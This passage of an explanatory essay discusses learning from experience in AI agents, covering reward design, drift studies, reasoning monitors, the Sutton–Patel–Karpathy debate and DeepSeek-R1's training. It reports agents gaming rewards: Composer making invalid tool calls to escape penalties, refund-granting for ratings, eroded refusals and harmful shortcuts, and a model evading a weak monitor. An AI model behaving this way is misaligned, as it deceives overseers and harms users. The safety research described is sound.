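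Byrnes suspects the important difference is that human social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, while the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose depend only on external events, such as a step count or a rating. He calls rewards of the second kind behaviourist. If someone secretly gave a mathematician a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and let them take the credit, other people would admire them as much as if they had found it themselves. But many mathematicians would not enjoy the admiration, because they would know they had not earned it.

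An AI version would need tools that read the agent's plans and feed what they find into the reward. A fitness assistant would then lose reward for planning to fake the steps, whatever the tracker recorded. The tools would have to be very reliable, because training would also reward any way of thinking they could not read. One commenter raised this worry, and the loan experiment gives it some support, because the model kept using information that its monitor could not detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

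## The risks and safety benefits Silver and Sutton expect

In a short section of "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton look forward to agents that run their own experiments in medicine, materials science and hardware design, but they also write that experiential learning "will increase certain safety risks". They expect agents to act alone for long periods, to reason in ways that are harder to interpret, and possibly to take people's jobs. They also argue that there are safety benefits, since such an agent can adapt when the world changes or when it upsets people, people can gradually correct a faulty reward, and the slowness of physical experiments may limit how fast AI improves itself. They offered no experiments to support these claims, but other researchers have since tested some of them.

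### Fewer chances to intervene

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people will have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act on their own for long periods, and conclude that such agents need "a high bar of trust and responsibility". A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent that moves money or runs laboratory equipment for months acts without that check. Silver and Sutton also think autonomy raises the risk of misuse.

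As an agent takes more actions, it soon becomes impossible for a person to check them all. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. Judging actions one at a time also works badly for an agent with long-term goals, because a step that looks pointless or harmful may be part of a good plan. Blocking every such step loses the benefit of the agent's planning, but a supervisor who gets used to allowing them may allow the start of a bad plan.

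Some commercial agents are already moving this way. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a user now typically responds within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect more capable agents to work in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge the finished result. They see an advantage in this because a verdict on finished work is clearer than a reaction to one edit. It also means that agents work for longer without anyone watching them.

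Silver and Sutton warn that automation could displace workers, even in long-term problem-solving and innovation, but they say little else about jobs. Employees now have an advantage over software because they get to know the clients and the company, and agents that learned on the job would remove it. Once one agent had spent a year learning a firm's accounts, the firm could easily run fifty copies of it. How soon this happens depends partly on which employers will accept a year of beginner's mistakes.

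### Adapting to change

Silver and Sutton point out that a fixed system can fail to notice that its circumstances have changed, for example because hardware has broken, a pandemic has altered how people live, or a discovery has set off rapid technological change. An agent that kept learning could adjust to all of these. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) goes further, arguing that a fixed policy is not the safer choice, even though developers can test it exhaustively before release, because it will either degrade as the world changes or need people to step in, and both are risky. A continual learner could also adapt to new safety laws without developers having to train a replacement from scratch.

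This is a good argument against never updating a system, but it does not show that learning during use is safer than retraining the system every few months and testing each version before release.

Silver and Sutton's more ambitious claim is that an agent could recognise when it was causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. They also expect signs of concern or distress to help correct a faulty reward. Both benefits depend on those signs reaching the agent, which may not hear from the people it harms.

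### Agents that drift as they learn

Since 2025, several groups have measured how agents' behaviour changes as they learn after release. Most of these agents are language models with frozen weights that save notes on past tasks and read them before new ones. This counts as learning from experience under Silver and Sutton's broad definition.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 and had collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The agent had adapted to a person's satisfaction, much as Silver and Sutton hope, but the company paying for the refunds did not give ratings.

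They also had a coding agent work through a set of programming problems three times and save the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code beforehand and 54.4% afterwards. Adding an instruction to treat the saved strategies as references, not rules, raised refusals to only 66.9%.

In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote the agents' memories themselves, for 40 cases in which some shortcut had always earned good feedback. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven leading models, the agents chose a harmful shortcut in about 72% of cases on average, and never without the memories. Because the memories were handwritten, the test shows how strongly a misleading history can affect an agent, but not how often agents would build up such a history themselves.

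Changing the weights also caused drift. Models trained on tasks they had generated gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. An agent that operated a computer and was retrained on its own failures lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

An agent can become less safe by learning from harmless experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on each of three safety tests. On a web browsing test, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check whether a longer prompt alone could explain this, the experimenters replaced the saved experience with extra instructions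 of the same length, and GPT-4o carried out 38%.

Their explanation is that notes about completed tasks only show the agent getting things done, so they push it to act when it should refuse. Agents that read more of these notes at a time behaved worse, and agents did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding notes about refusing harmful requests reduced the damage, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

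The size of the effect depends on how researchers choose their tests. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave a personal assistant access to a fictional person's e-mail, finances and health records, and let it rewrite its own instructions, memory or tools. They paired each learning assistant with a copy that could not change. The learning assistants completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed copies. The learning assistants also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed copies failed none.

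The zero is misleading, because an automated search had looked for tests that the twin would pass and the learner would fail. Across all the versions of the tests that the search tried, the learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). Even this gap may be too large, since the search kept revising the tests to widen it, but it is still reasonable evidence that the learning did some harm. In one case, an assistant wrote itself a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

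Drift can also make an agent less capable. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%. Using the tool less was the right adaptation to easy problems, but an agent that adapts to the situations it has recently met may be poorly prepared for different ones.

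These experiments only partly test what Silver and Sutton propose. Das and colleagues told the learners whether they had completed a task but hid the safety scores, so the learners had no signs of harm to adapt to. Language models also acquire much of their caution before release, and the later experience weakens it. Byrnes notes that he, Silver and Sutton are thinking of future systems that rely far more on reinforcement learning than today's models do. Such a system might have less trained caution to lose, but its caution would depend almost entirely on its reward.

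### Losing readable reasoning

One way to detect drift in an agent is to read its written reasoning. Das and colleagues found that in Kimi K2.5's reasoning, the learner overrode a safety boundary in 39% of cases, compared with 21% for its frozen copy. A monitor that read this reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was inside the tool.

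Silver and Sutton expect agents to replace humanlike reasoning with something more efficient, such as symbolic or continuous computations. They point out that AlphaProof already proved theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, and they concede that the change may make AI harder to interpret.

The concern is reasonable. Language models reason in readable words mainly because they learned from human text. If an agent were rewarded only for results, training would not keep its reasoning readable when another form worked better. A world model would help only a little, because people could inspect the rewards it predicted but might not be able to interpret its internal state. A health assistant's internal state would not have to resemble a patient, just as MuZero's did not have to resemble a chessboard.

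Reasoning is also becoming harder to read in today's language models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although OpenAI rates the model as better aligned overall. The monitoring finding rests largely on adversarial tests. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped architecture, which passes signals through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. This threat to readability came from the network's design, so avoiding experiential agents would not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

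### Tests that go out of date

Silver and Sutton hardly discuss what continual learning does to safety testing. Developers test a model before release and assume that people will use that same model. This is more or less true if the model's weights are frozen and it saves no notes. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), continual learning could undermine rules that depend on testing a model, because a safe model could become unsafe after release. Malicious users might feed it harmful data, or it might lose its safety training as it learned other things.

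Retesting after every change would help, but only if the tests cover the abilities that may be lost. *Thomson* (2026), which covers further training an existing model for professional work, warns that losses may occur in abilities that tests of the new skills do not measure. Robots are harder to retest. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) calls exhaustive retesting of robot models impractical because they can face too many situations and do not always respond the same way, so a loss may stay hidden until something goes wrong. No current humanoid robot has a mechanism that protects safety-critical skills from later updates, according to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), and there is no accepted test of whether such robots improve with use.

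As a compromise, Cursor collects users' reactions to one version of Composer, computes new weights, reruns the tests and releases the new version only if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Composer is a rapid series of frozen models. This is practical because all users' reactions feed into a single model. If a million people each had a health assistant that learned from them alone, the developer would have a million different agents to test.

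Frequent tests can also miss a sudden change. The customer-service agent was still behaving well at round 50, but one refund changed its behaviour within the next ten rounds. A developer would need a way to tell which experiences were likely to cause such a change.

### Mistakes made in the real world

An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes. The problem of safe exploration is how it can try enough new things to learn without doing unacceptable harm. This problem hardly mattered for the game programs. But Silver and Sutton call for methods of "real-world exploration" that find behaviours radically different from what people would expect, and people are least able to predict the dangers of such behaviours.

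Rare accidents are especially hard to learn about from experience. Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery robot a minute, but one time in 100 the robot knocks somebody over. After 50 trips, there is a 60% chance that the robot hasn't knocked anyone over, so it will probably rate the shortcut highly. If 10,000 robots each took the shortcut once a day and pooled their experience, they would discover the danger on the first day, but only after about 100 accidents.

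Researchers have proposed several remedies. An agent can take only actions it can undo, or a separate program can block any action that breaks a stated rule. Developers can also limit how much each update changes the policy and train an agent to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. But someone has to know the rule or recognise which actions are irreversible, and an agent that avoids the unfamiliar will make fewer of the discoveries that Silver and Sutton want.

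Learning from real users can work well when mistakes do little harm. In a live comparison, retraining Composer on users' reactions made its edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied replies from users 3.1% less common. Its mistakes were mostly bad suggestions that a programmer could reject.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating. In a simulation, a cheating model scores higher, but a user whose program doesn't work will complain, which alerts the developers. Their examples support this only in part. Composer learned to make invalid requests to its tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers discarded those cases and it escaped the penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. The developers found this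 second habit by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward. They had to be tracking the right statistic to find it, and an edit that introduced a hidden security flaw might not have shown up in any statistic they tracked.

### How much does physical time slow things down?

The last safety benefit Silver and Sutton expect is that physical experience takes time, which "may provide a natural brake" on AI improving itself. For example, even if an AI designs a new drug, the trials cannot finish overnight. As worded, the claim covers only progress that relies on physical experience.

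Much experience is not physical. AlphaProof generated its hundred million proofs with a program that checks them, without waiting for the outside world. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would have taken about 560 years at one hour per game. Computing power was the limit in both cases. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a company that also plans to use simulations.

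An AI improving itself would mostly be doing software research, which means writing programs and running experiments on computers. Jackson and colleagues say that reinforcement learning suits coding so well partly because a coding environment is much easier to simulate accurately than a robot's. The brake is therefore weakest in the work that matters most for self-improvement, though it doesn't disappear, because large training runs take time and new chips come from physical factories.

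Agents can learn faster even when their experience is physical. A thousand robots can gather a thousand days of practice in one day. A value function lets an agent learn from early signs of success before the final result, and a world model lets it rehearse actions without taking them. These methods can't replace a drug trial that must follow patients for two years, because the agent has no reliable early sign of a side effect that nobody has seen before.

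Slow feedback also delays the discovery of harm. If an assistant's advice damages people's health over five years, the agent and its developers may need five years to find out, while the assistant keeps giving the advice to new users. Simulation is the usual way to avoid both the delay and the harm from real mistakes, and physical time will be less of a constraint as simulators improve.

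## Late 2025: whether pretraining on human text is a good start

An agent that begins with no knowledge makes many of its worst mistakes early, so what an agent knows at the start matters. Silver and Sutton's paper allowed language models some role in an agent that learns from experience. In the interview of 26 September 2025, Sutton told Patel that a language model was the wrong starting point, while Patel thought it was the natural one. Within a week Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, joined the debate with an argument about evolution.

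### Sutton's objection to the word "prior"

Patel suggested that pretraining gives a model a good prior, which is what a learner believes before it has seen any evidence. The model will get some answers right from the beginning, and reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever led to them.

Sutton replied that a prior is an initial guess at the truth, so there has to be a truth to guess at. A chess player's hunch about a move is a prior because the move will either help to win the game or not. A language model in conversation normally gets no signal of whether its reply was right, because it has no goal that the reply could serve.

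Patel said the models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton did not count this as a goal, because predicting tokens does not change the tokens. He follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a system that only predicts is not intelligent, however good its predictions are.

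Sutton's argument works against a pretrained model that gets no further training, but Patel was asking about one that goes on to learn from rewards. Sutton himself said that in reinforcement learning, people can supply knowledge about the right thing to do, which the agent can then check. It should not matter that the agent couldn't check this knowledge when it acquired it. Someone who reads cookbooks before ever cooking can't test the advice yet, but once they start to cook, they can treat it as a set of guesses and test them.

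### What a text model learns about the world

Patel also argued that a network can't predict trillions of tokens of text without building a world model. Sutton answered that the next token is an action because it is what the model should say. He added that people have a model of the world and language models only mimic them. Treating the next token as an action describes a chatbot in use better than pretraining. In a training document, the next token may be a patient's temperature, the score in a match report or the other person's answer in a transcript. To predict these, the network has to predict what happened, at least as somebody recorded it.

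Predicting what happened is still different from predicting what an action will cause. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% in severe cases and from 4% to 2% in mild ones, and doctors give it only to severe patients. In their records, 20% of treated patients die and 4% of untreated ones do. A model that learned from these records without knowing how ill each patient was would predict that the drug makes death five times as likely. An agent that gave the drug to some patients of each kind and not to others would find that it helps.

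Human text also contains the results of such experiments, along with many warnings about the mistake. A pretrained model therefore learns a great deal second-hand about the consequences of actions. It can't learn from text anything that nobody has tried or written down, such as how one particular customer reacts to reminders.

Patel called much of this a debate about words in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, published about a week later. He conceded that nobody trains language models specifically to predict the effects of their actions. But he thought that denying that they have world models meant defining the term by how a world model is built and ignoring what language models can evidently do. He thought the useful question was whether a model of what people say helps a system start learning from real results.

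His main evidence was mathematics. Language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. Sutton agreed that such a model has the goal of finding the proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because working out what follows from a set of assumptions is computation, much like planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world from experience. That is a reason to doubt that the Olympiad result will carry over to other kinds of work, but it isn't a reason to start without a language model.

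The two also disagreed about what the mathematics result showed. Patel saw models that had gone from addition to Olympiad problems as generalising more and more widely. Sutton said nobody knows what the models had seen in training, and that finding the solution to a problem that has only one does not count as generalising. He wanted to see a system that, when several solutions fit, chooses the one that also works elsewhere, and he said nothing in the standard training method favours that one. Patel pointed to coding models, whose designs programmers were finding less sloppy than before. Sutton credited the researchers, who adjust a system until it generalises well.

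### Is imitation a kind of reinforcement learning?

Patel later argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses a token and gets a reward based on how well it predicted the true one.

The mathematics partly supports him. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the true token. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise log p. Now imagine a reinforcement learner that guesses one token, earning 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is not. Its expected reward is exactly p. The two adjustments are related by

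gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

so both methods push the weights in the same direction, and only the size of the push differs.

The difference in size matters a lot, though. If p is one in a thousand, the reinforcement learner will need about a thousand guesses before it gets any reward, while pretraining shows the model the right token immediately. This is a large part of why models learn so efficiently from text. The other difference is that, as Sutton remarked, predicting tokens does not influence them, so during pretraining the model gets no practice at dealing with the results of its own choices.

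### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

People who believe that a machine could learn everything from its own experience usually point to AlphaZero and to animals. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, doubts both examples. He considers Go a harder version of noughts and crosses, too simple and closed for AlphaZero's success to be much evidence about the real world. He also thinks animals are far from blank slates at birth.

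Karpathy's example is a baby zebra, which can run around and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It could not do this if it started by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest fine-tunes something powerful that was already there. AI developers are not going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain on internet documents, which can give billions of weights a sensible starting point. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He thinks the result is less like an animal than a ghost, an imperfect replica of the people who wrote the documents.

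When Patel interviewed Karpathy on the podcast in October (*Andrej Karpathy*), he objected that evolution and pretraining pass on different things. He argued that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain, so evolution must have found the learning algorithm, while pretraining supplies knowledge.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.78 gigabytes. (Patel said three gigabytes, which is the size if each base pair is stored as a full byte.) The 70 billion weights of Llama 3-70B, at the usual 16 bits each, take up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much. The human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body.

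The genome therefore can't specify every connection in a brain, but it can still encode a good deal, because a short rule can describe a very large structure. The rule "connect each cell to its hundred nearest neighbours in the next layer" is the same length whether the layer has a thousand cells or a billion. Genes can determine the layout of the brain, the circuits that produce the rhythm of walking, drives such as hunger and fear, and the way connections change with use. They can also prepare an animal to learn a particular thing at a particular time. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. It inherits the tendency to follow but has to learn what its mother looks like.

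A genome can't hold the position of a waterhole, the vocabulary of a language or the law of contract, because there is too much of this kind of knowledge and it changes faster than genes do. Yet it makes up much of what a model gets from text, so Patel is right that the analogy is loose. But he overstated the point when he said that evolution does not really give us knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The genome has room for it, since its 0.78 gigabytes would hold the text of more than a thousand novels.

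Karpathy accepted part of Patel's objection. He said pretraining fills the network with facts and separately builds small circuits for recognising and continuing patterns, which let a model adapt to new material in its context window. He considers these circuits the valuable part and suspects the facts hold models back, because models rely on what they remember in unfamiliar situations. He would like to strip out most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core". Mowshowitz doubts this is possible, because he thinks a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would in effect be rather stupid.

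On this account, pretraining is like evolution, and adapting to the context is like learning during a lifetime. Patel supported the comparison with a calculation. Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-weight version stores only about 0.07 bits for each token it read in training. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context window, some 35 million times as much. The ratio exaggerates the difference because it compares storage rather than information, and a token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, however much memory the model uses to hold it. But Karpathy agreed with the broader point that a model's recall of its training data is hazy, like a person's memory of a book read a year ago, while it can use its context directly.

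The zebra example shows that animals are poor evidence for learning from scratch, but it doesn't show that text is a good replacement for what a zebra inherits. Evolution works by trial and error, and it passed on the reflexes that kept zebras alive. Text contains whatever people thought worth writing, much of which nobody ever tested. Sutton could accept that an agent needs a head start and still object to getting it from the internet.

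### Do children learn by imitating?

In the interview, Patel assumed that children begin by imitating, and Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He said infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. A baby may want to make its mother's sound, but it has no example of the muscle movements that produce it. He added that psychologists recognise basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He also said that squirrels do without school, and that school is a special case that no theory of learning should be based on.

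For the first weeks of life, the evidence has shifted toward his view. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths, suggesting that people are born able to match what they see to what they do. Several later studies failed to find the effect. One of the most thorough, by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues in 2016, tested 106 babies four times between the ages of one and nine weeks. The babies were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one as after seeing the same one. Meltzoff and others disputed the methods. In 2021 Jacqueline Davis and colleagues pooled the published studies and found a positive effect on average, but its size varied with which researchers ran the study. Some groups may be better at detecting newborn imitation, or it may not exist.

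Older children certainly imitate, and sometimes copy even useless actions. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult used a stick to get a reward out of a puzzle box and included some unnecessary actions. When the box was transparent, so anyone could see that those actions did nothing, young chimpanzees left them out, but three- and four-year-old children still copied them.

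This looks foolish with a puzzle box, but it can be a good policy when the learner can't tell which steps matter. Patel described anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. A hunter has to make bait, find the seal and process the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could reason out the whole procedure alone. According to Patel, Henrich thinks the young have to copy their elders before they can make small changes, and that this is how knowledge builds up over generations.

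Sutton agreed, but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction. Patel had argued earlier that researchers should want to know what makes people special, since no other animal has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor. Sutton replied that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel's argument is stronger if the aim is a machine that can do science or run a company, since doctors and engineers learned hardly any of what they know through their own trial and error. But Sutton has a good point about how copying works. Young zebra finches memorise an adult's song, then practise for weeks until their own song matches it. This counts against his claim that nature has no imitation, but it fits what he said about babies, because the bird hears the song it is aiming for and has to discover the muscle movements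 by trial and error.

Karpathy agrees with Sutton about this. He writes that animals watch demonstrations, but no other animal moves their limbs for them while they learn. The closest case he can think of is holding a child's hand to guide a spoon. He suggests that the machine equivalent of human learning would be to show a model a problem with a worked example, let it try, and reward it if the answer is right.

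Text is unusual because a model can reproduce an example just by outputting the same tokens. A robot that reads how to tie a knot still has to work out the movements. Pretraining on text should therefore help most with work that people do in writing, including programming, and less with work that they do with their hands.

### Does AlphaZero's lesson carry over?

Sutton's other argument was historical. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with language models and then use large amounts of computing power to learn from experience. Sutton granted that in every example of the bitter lesson, people could have started with human knowledge and added the scalable methods afterwards, and that nothing was wrong with this in principle. In practice, he said, it had always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge, and others with a more scalable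 method then overtake them.

Go is his best example, because AlphaZero learned without human games and ended up stronger than AlphaGo. Patel points out that AlphaGo was already superhuman. He thinks that at a large enough scale, human data does no harm but stops helping much. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Sutskever also expects pretraining data to run out. In November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

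The move that baffled experts in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol supports Patel's argument. AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games, estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a person would play it. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search rated the resulting positions as good. Starting from human games did not limit AlphaGo to human moves, because it could use search to check other moves.

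Random play in Go also earns rewards, since every game ends and one side wins, but random behaviour on a computer desktop earns almost none. Suppose booking a train ticket takes ten correct clicks, each chosen from 50 places. An agent clicking at random would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. A pretrained model that chose the right place half the time would succeed about once in 1,000, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to learn from.

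Karpathy worked on this problem at OpenAI on a project called Universe, which tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that it was far too early. Agents that press keys and click at random get too few rewards to learn from. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, and these are much more competent. The comparison isn't controlled, because computers and neural networks also improved a great deal in the meantime.

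Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools, allows a better test. In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to imitate people in 70,000 hours of online video, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The network made a diamond pickaxe, one of the hardest tools to get, in 2.5% of its ten-minute games. A network that started from random weights earned almost no reward with the same reinforcement learning.

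This evidence for starting from human data looked strong until Danijar Hafner and colleagues built DreamerV3, an agent that collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. It learned a world model and practised inside it. Its designers did help by rewarding it at each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, such as collecting wood, and by letting it craft an item with a single action, while OpenAI's agent had to move a mouse around the crafting menu. But OpenAI's agent also had rewards for intermediate items and still failed without the videos. So a better learning algorithm can replace some of what human examples provide. Neither experiment is much evidence about jobs in which nobody can list the milestones in advance.

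There is also some evidence that a strong prior can get in the way. Karpathy had recently written nanochat, a small but complete imitation of ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code, with his own routine for keeping several processors synchronized. The coding models he tried kept recommending the standard component for this, which he had left out on purpose. Mowshowitz had noticed the same habit, and wrote that telling the models about the unusual choice did not overcome their expectation. These were the models of October 2025, and later ones may do better, but one would expect this kind of failure from a system that had learned mostly from what people usually do.

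Sutton's own answer to the problem of starting from nothing is to copy an agent that has already learned, rather than to use human text. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital agent could do it once and a copy could be the starting point for the next. He thought this would be a huge saving, and much more important than learning from people. Slow early learning would then be acceptable, since only one agent would have to go through it. That first agent would still face the odds in the ticket example, unless somebody gave it easier things to learn first.

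### What they still disagree about

By October, Patel had accepted much of Sutton's criticism. Most of the computing power spent on a language model goes into running it, and the model learns nothing while it runs. Even its training is inefficient. At 250 words a minute, day and night, a person would need about 86,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. He also accepted that reinforcement fine-tuning depends on people more than it seems to, because people design the tasks.

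Patel expects that someone will eventually find a general method that needs no initial knowledge, and that it will probably outperform the best systems trained by then. If language models reach general intelligence first, he thinks the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. He still disagrees with Sutton about the order of events. Evolution produced an agent that learns from rewards and can choose to imitate, while AI developers began with an imitator and are now using rewards to turn it into an agent. Patel sees no proof that this can't work, but admits that it might not.

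Karpathy also conceded that people have shaped language models at every stage, including their text, fine-tuning examples and practice tasks, and that nobody has a single algorithm that could be released into the world to learn from experience alone. He treats the bitter lesson as an ideal to aim for that practical systems may never reach, and gives a double-digit percentage chance that he is wrong. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the emphasis on continual learning. He suspects that the important difference between people and language models is how much they learn from each example.

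According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton said in 2026 that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's summary gives only the fraction, so matching it to one of the four parts of his agent would be a guess. The estimate is more favorable to language models than his earlier comment to Patel that training without a goal was "exactly starting in the wrong place", though he could hold both views. A language model might contain a quarter of what an intelligent agent needs and still be a bad place to start, if pretraining left the network less able to learn afterwards. The nearest thing to evidence for this is the finding by Springer and colleagues that some smaller models became harder to fine-tune after very long pretraining.

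## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning on language models compared with lifelong learning

Sutton's objection to starting from human text would matter less if a pretrained model could then learn well from its own attempts. When he spoke to Patel, developers could already train models on their own attempts through reinforcement fine-tuning. This method has produced striking results, but it differs in several ways from the lifelong learning that Sutton wants.

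### One round of training

One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A round of training on one problem goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a score, 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
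3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference is that answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights, making answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.
5. The model starts the next problem with an empty context. Only the change in the weights carries over.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average score is 2/8 = 0.25, so the advantages are:

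right answer: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong answer: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

DeepSeek also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.43 here. That gives +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. The division makes rare successes count for more, since a single right answer out of eight would get +2.65. Two other terms in the algorithm keep the model from changing too much at once.

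If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A problem is useful only while the model solves it some of the time, so somebody has to find problems of the right difficulty. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 would contain a right answer only about 15% of the time.

GRPO has no value function, so every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including those in a pointless detour, much as a chess program without a value function would credit the blunders in a game it won. DeepSeek left out the value function because the network for it is usually about as large as the model itself and would have to predict the final score from a half-written answer that the model may later revise. DeepSeek also found that PPO, an older algorithm with a value function, came close to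 GRPO on mathematics after careful tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a 671-billion-parameter model that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It skipped training on worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates.

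The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human participant's. Its answers also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. It checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to write "wait" much more often while reconsidering a step.

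R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For the public version, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, further rounds of training, and a reward for sticking to one language. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and was much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions. It was worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The language reward also slightly reduced performance. These results give some support to Silver and Sutton's suspicion that human language is not the best medium for reasoning, though R1 differed from R1-Zero in too many ways to isolate the cause.

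*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it was built on. Nearly all the money therefore went to the earlier model, which had learned mostly by imitation. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining data included so much mathematics and code that this model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside DeepSeek's models.

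The method also depends on a reliable way to check answers. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had no program that could mark the answers, so it trained a second network to score them. It found that long training against such a network could lead to reward hacking, so it used these scores only for the last 400 updates. It left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it could not easily tell whether they were correct.

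### AlphaProof and learning during the exam

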